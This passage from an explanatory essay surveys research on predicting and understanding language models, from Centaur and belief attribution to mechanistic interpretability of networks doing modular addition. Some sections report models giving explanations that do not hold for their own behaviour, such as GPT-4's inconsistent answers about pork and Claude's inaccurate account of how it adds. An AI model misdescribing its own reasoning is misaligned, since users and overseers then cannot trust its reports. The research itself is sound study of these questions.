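| Logical reasoning, which the training data did not include | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

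Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a gambling task on its own, with each choice building on its earlier ones, and it scored an average of 54.1, close to people's 52.8. In another test, Centaur predicted human choices in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's choices with only 35%. They take this as a sign that the model is humanlike. But a model trained to predict people could easily fail to predict anything else, whether or not it used the same steps people do.

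Critics object that Centaur matches people's outputs without showing anything about the process behind them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour and not of cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and the same method could fit any behaviour, human or not. *Centaur: A model without a theory* is also critical, but describes the collection of experiments as a useful resource for training and testing language models.

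The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked for signs that Centaur works differently from people. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond. Bowers compares Centaur and a person to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work differently. The memory result is stronger evidence of a different process than this analogy, which shows only that different processes can produce the same output. The memory test found a large difference in output, and the human limit it exceeded probably reflects how people remember things.

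Binz and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but in their paper they describe Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind, which they say still has to be worked out. They also give an example of how Centaur could help. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked it to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

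This rule predicted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur did. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In one of them, the first and fourth experts liked product A, and the second, third and fourth liked product B. The rule predicted B, which more experts liked, but the participant chose A, which the most reliable expert liked. The researchers changed the rule so that people weigh both considerations at once. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this reduced the rule's score from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

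Researchers can state the new rule in one sentence and use it to work out what would change a person's choice. People may not actually follow this rule, since another might fit their choices equally well. Still, anything the researchers learned about these choices came from the rule. Centaur had already predicted the choices just as well, but running it had only helped them see where to look for a better rule.

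### When nobody can survey the steps

A process is epistemically opaque to a person when she can't survey the steps that lead to its result. The term comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. A process can be opaque even when every step is open to inspection. Anyone can look up the state of any transistor in the simulated chip, for example, but nobody can take in 1.5 gigabytes of transistor states every second.

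*Co-Simulations of Brain Language Processing using Neural Language Models* (Angius, Perconti and colleagues, 2024) uses a robot lobster to explain how opacity changes what scientists can learn from a simulation. The robot's builders wanted to know how lobsters follow a chemical trail to food. They guessed that a stronger signal at the antenna on one side drives the legs on the other side harder, which turns the animal towards the food. They built a robot with two sensors and two wheels that worked this way. It found the source from 60 centimetres away but not from 100. Because the builders had put the mechanism into the robot themselves, they knew that the failure counted against their guess, and they rejected it.

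Neuroscientists who use a language model to predict brain activity know how the model learned, but not what mechanism it ended up with. Even a successful prediction therefore doesn't tell them which hypothesis about the brain it supports. Angius and colleagues argue that researchers then have to use the brain to test ideas about the model, as well as using the model to test ideas about the brain.

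The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that neuroscientists pay for accuracy with understanding. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, compares methods for working out an intended arm movement from activity in the motor cortex. An early method from the 1980s assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction, and fires less the further the intended movement is from it. To decode a movement, researchers treat each neuron as an arrow and add the arrows up:

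intended direction = direction of the sum of (activity above baseline × preferred direction)

If a neuron that prefers "right" and a neuron that prefers "up" are equally active, the method predicts a diagonal movement. If the second becomes more active, the predicted movement tilts upwards. Some of the method's assumptions are false, such as that the preferred directions are evenly spread, but anyone who knows the method can tell roughly what it will predict. Chirimuuta argues that this makes a model intelligible, following the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its typical consequences without exact calculation. Later methods use neural networks and are more accurate, but nobody can anticipate their predictions in this way.

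Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, agree that accurate models are often harder to understand. They deny that this leaves scientists with less understanding of the brain, because understanding a model is different from using it to understand something else. Suppose some behaviour depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding estimates of two of them, and he understands this simple model perfectly. Alice's model includes all five, with different weights. She muddles the weights and always forgets the fifth factor, but she still predicts the behaviour better than Bob does. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, she understands the behaviour better.

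The example doesn't settle much, because it compares Alice and Bob by their predictions, and Chirimuuta accepts that complex models predict better. Alice also knows what her factors are and how they combine, so she can tell what would happen if the third one increased. Someone with an opaque network would have the predictions without this knowledge. Chirimuuta doubts that recovering this knowledge would be enough for understanding. In a later passage that Crook and Kästner quote, she argues that even if researchers could write out a trained network's equations, these would have too many terms for anyone to get a feel for how the system behaves.

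Crook and Kästner's better example is a study of working memory. Researchers trained networks to remember items during a delay, and gave some networks a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections after use. Both kinds of network coped with distractions, but those with the mechanism coped better with losing connections, and their activity was more like activity in the front of a primate's brain. The researchers learned something about what this mechanism might do for the brain without first working out every step in either kind of network.

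This seems enough to refute the claim that opaque models must reduce understanding. It also fits Chirimuuta's point about individual models, because the researchers came to understand the effect of a part they had designed, not the steps the networks had learned. Whether people can recover those steps by reverse-engineering the networks is a separate question.

### Learning from an answer you can't explain

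People's own mental simulations can also be opaque to them. People are much better at judging which of two glasses of water will pour first when they imagine tilting them, though few could say how they know. In *Learning through Simulation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo ask how anyone can learn from such an answer. The person hasn't observed anything, because she has received no new evidence from outside. She hasn't inferred the answer either, if inferring means taking certain premises to support a conclusion, because she can't identify the premises. She may not even know whether the answer came from picturing the glasses or from imagining the feel of turning her hands.

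Aronowitz and Lombrozo say that someone in this position can learn the answer without knowing which inputs or features of the process led to it (the attribution question) or what justifies it (the warrant question). Her motor system may already have linked the width of a glass to the angle at which it pours, but in a form that could guide her hand but not her speech. The simulation produces an answer that she can put into words and reason from, which Aronowitz and Lombrozo call representational extraction.

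One run doesn't show her how the process works, but she can run it again with changes. If she imagines more water in both glasses, they pour sooner, but the wide glass still pours first. If she makes them equally wide, they pour together. She learns that the width, not the amount of water, decides which glass pours first, which partly answers the attribution question. Aronowitz and Lombrozo accept that she will usually need some inference to learn this from the results.

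A person can't answer the warrant question by imagination alone. In another example, a golfer's imagined shots land further to the left than her real ones. By imagining more shots, she only learns more about what her own model predicts. She can discover and correct the bias by comparing imagined shots with real ones.

They think simulation plays a similar part in physics. Two groups tested a theory about particles in a lattice, and the results of one group, in Zurich, seemed to conflict with it. A third group then simulated what the experimenters should have seen if the theory were true, and the simulated results closely resembled the Zurich group's. Before the simulation, the physicists had the theory and the evidence, but they hadn't been able to work out what the theory implied.

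On this account, emulation can lead to understanding even if a single run doesn't provide it. The understanding comes mostly from choosing what to vary and comparing the results, which requires having something sensible to vary. The man in Searle's Chinese room could change one symbol in a question and see how the answer changed. He might do this for years and learn a great deal about which shapes go together without learning what any of them mean.

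### What has to be added?

Running a system's steps from the right starting point is enough to predict what it will do. To explain or change the system, a person first has to pick out what matters. The simulated chip contains an adder, but the simulation doesn't mark where the adder begins and ends. An engineer groups some transistors together, sees that they add, and can then ignore most of what each one does.

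It also helps to know what would change the result, but only if the facts are about the right parts. Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in turn and collected thousands of such facts, but learned little from them. Knowing that Donkey Kong won't start without a particular transistor tells us about only one game. Knowing which sums go wrong without a particular carry is more useful because it applies to every program the chip could run, including ones nobody has tested.

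A third possible addition is compression, or finding a short description that covers many cases. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that good theories are short enough to fit in people's heads, where people can simulate them, and that this produces the feeling of understanding. It describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a neural network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to report the forces on the planets, its answers implied different laws of gravity for different sets of orbits. The simulated planets had all followed a single law, Newton's, in which the force F between masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

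F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Someone who knows this law can say, without calculating an orbit, that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. She can apply it to a rocket as easily as to a planet.

Even a correct short description has limits. The odd-even rule for gears misleads someone who doesn't know why it works. If Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, as Wolfram believes, someone who has memorized it must still run it to find out what it produces.

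## How far does treating a language model like a human mind get people?

A large language model computes each word from billions of learned numbers, so nobody can run its steps in their head. But its users can answer many of the same questions, so they can try to predict its answers by asking themselves what they would say.

Treating a language model like a human mind has a good chance of predicting what it will do, because the text it learns to predict is mostly human writing. If most people would finish "She put the kettle on and made a cup of" with "tea", most writers did too, and so will the model. Developers then usually train it further on answers that people wrote or preferred. A user can therefore expect a model to offer sympathy when she mentions a death in the family, or to treat "Can you shorten this letter?" as a request rather than a question about its abilities. Before Binz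 and his colleagues turned it into Centaur, Llama 3.1 already predicted people's choices in psychology experiments almost as well as specialised models did.

This training rewards a model for producing the text a person would produce, whatever steps the model takes to get there. At best, this produces an input-output match, like the one between Ben and Ana. People who treat a language model like a human mind should therefore do best with its ordinary answers and worst with its mistakes.

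### What one answer reveals about the next

People judge each other's knowledge from small samples. Someone who watches a colleague solve a university physics problem assumes the colleague can add fractions, but learns nothing about whether he reads Japanese novels. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how people apply this habit to language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

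The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not lead people to revise their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would, and showed participants more of those. They collected 18,972 examples in all. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, so people evidently generalize consistently.

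People don't always generalize correctly from a language model's answers. Llama-2 70B, for example, kept track of three football players as they swapped positions, then failed at an almost identical puzzle. It also worked out a quantity in economics but got a simple sum wrong. In both cases, seeing the correct answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

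Errors like these can make a better model less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees A fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. A user who sees B succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks the same number of questions about each, a third of B's answers will be wrong.

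To find out whether this happens, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations would fit the actual answers of eight models. Let b be a person's estimate that the model will be right, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for one question is

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

A larger α gives more weight to the model's mistakes and represents a more cautious user. She relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), so she needs to be 50% confident if α is 1 and 99% confident if α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

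| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% | User needs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score for the least cautious user and the worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

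The evidence for this reversal is weak. In the last column, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it roughly a 62% chance of getting those questions right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. This gap may be due to chance, since the researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe and sampled only 500 pairs of questions. The evidence shows more clearly that people had trouble predicting the mistakes of any of the eight models.

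Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge AI by what is difficult for humans. Participants drew strong conclusions about AI when it failed at a task people find easy or succeeded at one they find hard. This makes sense when judging people, because almost anyone who can do hard calculus can also do easy calculus. But a model can fail at an easy task and still be good overall, so the same inference may lead people to reject a useful system or trust an unreliable one.

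Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that this unevenness provokes two contradictory reactions. People think the model must understand something when it succeeds at the hard task, but that it can't understand anything when it fails at the easy one. Freeborn suggests that neural networks often have a "fractured" understanding, made up of many fragments that are each reliable within their own area. If he is right, a correct answer is evidence that the model can handle the next question only when both questions fall within the same fragment, and users can't easily tell where a fragment ends.

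### Would it choose what I would choose?

Many decisions that people might leave to an AI system have no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people in the United States to make nine decisions about tokens worth real money. The participants then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot (in fact GPT-4o) instructed to decide on behalf of a user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the actual average.

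| Decision | People's average choice | People's average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| How often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
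| A number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of everyone's average | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In eight of the nine decisions, people expected GPT-4o to differ from humans in the right direction, but by far too little. For the gift to a stranger, their prediction covered only a fifth of the distance from the human average to GPT-4o's:

(31.7 − 27.3) / (48.9 − 27.3) = 0.20

This was their best result, and for the number game the fraction was only 0.08. In the ninth decision, the bet at 35%, they expected GPT-4o to be slightly bolder than people, but it was much more cautious.

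They couldn't have fixed this by thinking of the chatbot as a slightly kinder or more careful person. GPT-4o gave away more than people did, but it rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always earns more by refusing to. It bet less than people when the odds were barely favourable and more when they were clearly favourable.

People's predictions also followed their own choices. A participant who gave away 10 tokens more than another typically expected GPT-4o to give away about 3.5 more. He and colleagues later asked 300 new people to predict the choices of other people. Their own choices affected these predictions about as strongly, but the predictions were much more accurate. Participants expected 56% of people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55% did. So people may well use their own choices to predict a chatbot's in the same way that they predict each other's,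 and this works better for people because they are alike.

The participants seem to have simulated the chatbots with too little adjustment, as the buyers did when they guessed the owners' prices for a mug. The argument from error doesn't establish this, because the participants may instead have held a false theory that chatbots choose much as people do. In either case, those who had used AI more did not predict its choices noticeably better.

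GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers had it answer without writing out any reasoning first. Newer models may choose more as people expect, but the researchers think people's own choices will continue to influence those expectations. A generous person and a selfish one can't both be right if each expects the same model to choose as they would.

They also show that a better model can leave such people worse off. Suppose a user's guesses are typically off by 10 points, and finding the right answer herself would take too long. A model is always off by 21 points, but she thinks its errors are half their real size. She expects it to be off by 10.5, so she keeps guessing. Then a new version is always off by 19. She expects it to be off by 9.5, so she leaves the decision to the model, and her typical error rises from 10 points to 19.

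People may also rely on AI more than they mean to. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task.

### Does it help to ask the model why?

People who can't predict what a friend will say can ask for his reasons. If he says eagles can fly because all birds can, they will expect him to say that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model's explanations also help people predict its answers to other questions. They call how well an explanation does this its counterfactual simulatability.

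In their main test, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer. The researchers used the same two models to write ten related questions. Human annotators then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. It implied an answer about 59% of the time. The researchers compared these implied answers with what the model actually said:

precision = questions where the implied answer matched the model's / questions where the explanation implied an answer

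Precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Whether the model gave its explanation before or after its answer made little difference.

In one of the failures, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. Anyone reading this would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one. The explanation is reasonable and factually correct, so the user has no warning. Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were, and found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (about 0.02). The raters agreed with one another much more than that, so careless rating can't explain the result.

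Developers train models on explanations that people wrote, mostly about human decisions. A model can therefore give an explanation that would be true of a person but is false of itself, such as Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers. People's explanations of their own actions are not always accurate either, and the study did not test whether people would have been more consistent about pork.

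A precision of 80% doesn't show that an explanation helped, because someone who knows GPT-4's answer about the sandwich might guess its other answers equally well without the explanation. Two more recent studies therefore separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees the original question and the model's answer, then predicts its answer to a new question. The predictor then sees the explanation as well and predicts again, so any improvement must come from the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar comparison, with both people and language models as predictors.

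### One belief behind sixteen answers

Participants in these studies had to guess a model's responses from a single answer or from their own preferences. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) instead examined whether a model's answers fit together as they would if the model had beliefs.

One of their tests uses Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf. A language model read the transcript of a game and answered 16 questions about one player. Some asked how likely this player was to be the werewolf. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out, or whether to take a bet that wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise. If p is the probability that the player is the werewolf, the bet gains on average

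2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

so a model that follows its beliefs should accept whenever p is above one third.

Smolin and Wilder represented the model's assessment of each player as a single number, z, between 0 and 1. They assumed that a higher z always makes the model more likely to vote the player out or take the bet. They estimated z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. They did the same with decisions about screening patients for kidney disease and with forecasts of social science experiments.

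For the strongest of the nine models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ordered answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The weakest models were much less predictable. Some also required more certainty before acting when the question mentioned a bet, even if the stakes were the same, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest model. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

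A statistical model made these predictions, so we don't know how well people would do with the same information. The result also doesn't show that the models resemble human minds. A weather program that calculated the chance of rain and used it to recommend when to carry an umbrella would pass a similar test. Still, "belief" is a useful summary of how the strongest models make decisions of this kind. A user could therefore ask the model how likely something is, instead of asking herself.

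### An actor, a blurry copy or a reasoner

People often compare language models to something more familiar. Three popular comparisons each carry over a connected set of relations, as we would expect from Gentner's structure-mapping theory.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a chatbot plays a role, with the model as the actor and the helpful assistant that the user talks to as the character. The conversation so far is like a script, which limits what the character could plausibly say next. In one of their examples, a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may have no object in mind. If the user regenerates its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

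Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times. About half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave depended on which piece of reasoning it had started from. Some of a model's apparent beliefs seem to form during the conversation, as a character does in improvised theatre.

The comparison also suggests that a model will play whatever part it is given. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) told six models to play 391 real people from the UK, described by demographic and personality data. None of the models reproduced the people's opinions on three topics, or how those opinions changed after the people read Reddit comments. The descriptions had no consistent effect on the models' accuracy. A human actor might also fail with so little information, but we would expect the descriptions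 to help.

The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry copy of the text on the web. He based the comparison on a photocopier that saved memory by storing similar-looking patches of a page only once. When it copied a floor plan, it printed the same area on three rooms of different sizes. The numbers were sharp, so nobody could tell from the copy that anything was wrong. Similarly, a language model that has lost a detail may fill the gap with something plausible, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist.

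A model can summarise a story that its user has just made up, about characters whose names appear nowhere in its training text, which a mere copy of that text should not be able to do. Chiang anticipated part of the answer when he pointed out that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those. But if compression includes finding rules, we can't use the comparison with a compressed copy to work out what a model can't do, because that depends on which rules it has found.

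The third comparison is with a human reasoner, who has beliefs, draws conclusions from them and acts on the results. Someone using this comparison would correctly predict that a strong model will usually bet in line with the probabilities it states, but would wrongly expect GPT-4 to apply what it said about pork to the next question about pork. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports another failure, in which the models tested did not consistently keep matching people's answers after the researchers reworded moral scenarios.

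| Comparison | Relations that carry over | A prediction that succeeds | A prediction that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The script so far determines what the character says next | It may name a different object if asked to repeat its last reply | It will speak for a particular person once it has a description of them |
| Blurry copy | The copy keeps the general pattern, loses detail and fills the gaps | It will invent plausible references | It can't deal with a story nobody has written before |
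| Human reasoner | Beliefs lead to conclusions, and conclusions to decisions | Its bets will fit the probabilities it states | Its explanation of one answer will hold for the next |

These comparisons are most useful when they lead to different expectations. Suppose a model supports a claim by citing an article's author, title and year. Someone who thinks of the model as a human reasoner may assume that it remembers the article. If she thinks of it as a blurry copy, she will suspect that the citation blends several articles. If she thinks of it as an actor playing a scholar, she will expect it to give such a citation whether or not the article exists. Because these expectations differ, she has good reason to look the article up.

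### Are human concepts the best guide available?

Some philosophers hold that having beliefs just means behaving in ways that can be predicted well by attributing beliefs. Smolin and Wilder call this view interpretationism, and on it their strongest models would have beliefs, at least about werewolves and kidney disease. They don't take a side, but they point out that researchers already rely on human concepts to study whether AI systems are safe. For example, deceiving someone means knowingly misleading them, so researchers need some notion of what a model believes to tell whether it lied or made a mistake.

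Critics reply that people apply human concepts to language models because the concepts are convenient, not because they fit. *Position* (2024), a paper against exaggerated claims about AI, quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues, who describe self-knowledge as a "readily accessible base" for judging unknown agents. People use it whether or not it gives accurate results, and even a comparison meant only as a metaphor may change how they treat a machine. The paper adds that experts are also inclined to judge machines this way. Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng argue that research on language models benefits from thinking beyond human comparisons.

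The two sides are partly discussing different methods. A person can predict what a chatbot will do by imagining what she would do, using her own mind as the model. She can also ask it for a probability and work out how it should bet. This second method relies on a small theory of how beliefs guide decisions, and she doesn't need to share the chatbot's beliefs or reach them in the same way. The study of GPT-4o is evidence against the first method, while the Werewolf results support the second, at least for strong models and simple decisions.

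The critics could accept this and still object that the theory brings too many other assumptions with it. A user who decides that a model believes something may also assume, as would usually be true of a person, that it remembers how it found out, cares whether the belief is true and will say the same tomorrow.

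## What do researchers understand when they work out a network's own steps?

A user can ask a language model how likely something is, and work out from the answer how the model should bet, without knowing how the model reached that answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the trained network and try to work out the steps it takes to compute its outputs.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes the strictest standard researchers could aim for, simulatability. A person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A decision tree that asks a dozen yes-or-no questions about a patient would meet this standard. But Lipton points out that a very deep tree or a very long list of rules could be less transparent than a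 compact neural network.

Large language models fail this test by an enormous margin. According to Mistral (2026), its Large 4 model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, every active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 104 billion operations. At one operation a second, a person would need

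104 billion / 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 3,300 years

The thousandth step of Rule 30 would take her only six days. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks people's limits could differ by only several orders of magnitude. A limit of one hour would be too short by a factor of almost 30 million.

Even if she finished, she might understand very little, like someone who had worked through every transistor of the simulated chip. Researchers can already read every parameter of a network they have access to, and record how each part responds to any prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that these numbers don't explain the network. To understand what the network is doing, a person needs a much shorter description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) accordingly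 treats explanations as compressions, but of a special kind, since ordinary compression, such as a zip file, makes something shorter without making it easier to understand.

Lipton also describes a less demanding standard, decomposability, which requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. He warns that such meanings can be fragile. A simple model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also accounts for old age.

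### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a short description of a small network that adds numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 wraps around like the hours on a clock, returning to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 parameters.

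The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect at the sums it had never seen. They worked out that it then adds a and b as follows:

1. It represents each number as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of an angle. The angle for a is wa, where w is the size of one step.
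2. It combines the two points to get the point for a + b.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
4. It does this on several circles with different step sizes, and adds up the scores.

A person can follow the same method by hand with a smaller modulus. To add 5 and 4 modulo 7, she can use steps of 360 / 7 = 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

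The network doesn't have the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines, so it relies on a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For 5 and 4, this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine.

On this circle, the correct answer scores cos(0) = 1, but 1 and 3 still score cos(51.4°) = 0.62. She can better separate the correct answer from its neighbours by adding two circles on which the steps are two and three times as large.

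| Possible answer c | Score with a step of 51.4° | With a step of 102.9° | With a step of 154.3° | Total |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each wrong answer scores well on at most one circle, so the correct answer easily scores highest. Extra circles matter even more modulo 113, where the network used five, because on any single circle some wrong answer scores 0.998.

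The evidence for this description is unusually strong. The network scores every possible answer for every pair of inputs, which gives about 1.4 million scores, and a formula with one weight for each of the five circles accounts for 95% of their variation. Of the network's 512 neurons, the small units that each compute one number from their inputs, 433 closely followed a formula for a single circle. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' outputs with the values from the formulas, the network was just as accurate. Removing any of the five circles from the network's scores made its performance worse, while removing everything except the five circles improved it.

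The description also explained the network's sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five circles at each stage of training. They found that it had begun to build the method after about 1,400 passes, long before its answers to new sums improved. Those answers improved while the network was losing what it had memorised. The researchers still had no general way to predict when such an improvement would happen.

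*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method without trigonometry, explaining that the network treats numbers as rotations and adds them by carrying out one after the other. Someone who knows this can add 5 and 4 by imagining a dial turning, so the short description passes Lipton's test. The network itself fails the test because even one pass through its 226,000 parameters would take her five days.

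### The clock and the pizza

Networks that learn the same task don't always learn the same steps. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and others used one they call the Pizza.

The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. This point lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to tell which line the midpoint is closest to, which amounts to identifying a slice of the pizza. This is harder when the midpoint is near the centre, so the score for each answer is

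|cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the first circle modulo 7, the Pizza method gives the correct answer a score of 0.90 for 5 + 4, but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, although both sums come to 2. The Clock method gives it a score of 1 in both cases. The reason is visible on an ordinary clock face, where 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums.

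Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by limiting each network to one circle at a time. One network's accuracy fell to zero when the two inputs were certain distances apart, as expected for the Pizza method, while the other's did not depend on the distance. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% of sums right and the Clock network got all of them. Like Ana and Ben, who multiply in different ways, the networks can give the same answers but be prone to different mistakes.

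Researchers now disagree about whether these are two algorithms or one. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons that contribute to a circle as one group, across hundreds of trained networks, and concluded that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes the two algorithms as versions of a single method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

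Some of this disagreement is about how finely to describe the steps. Someone studying how such networks add in general may reasonably group the two kinds of network together, while someone predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong may need to separate them. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also claim that the two kinds represent numbers in geometrically equivalent ways. This claim is about the networks themselves, so choosing a level of description can't settle it.

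A network can also look more complicated than it is because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every possible circle, which suggested a messy method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they too are adding, but they add exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
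|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, a person can write both numbers as powers of 3 and add their exponents, 4 and 5, to get 9. The exponents repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and the answer is 3 cubed, or 6 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 20 is 6 more than 14. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few circles remained. So when researchers fail to find a short description, there may be none, or they may be looking at the wrong arrangement.

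### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models also learn to add, among many other things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something people can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

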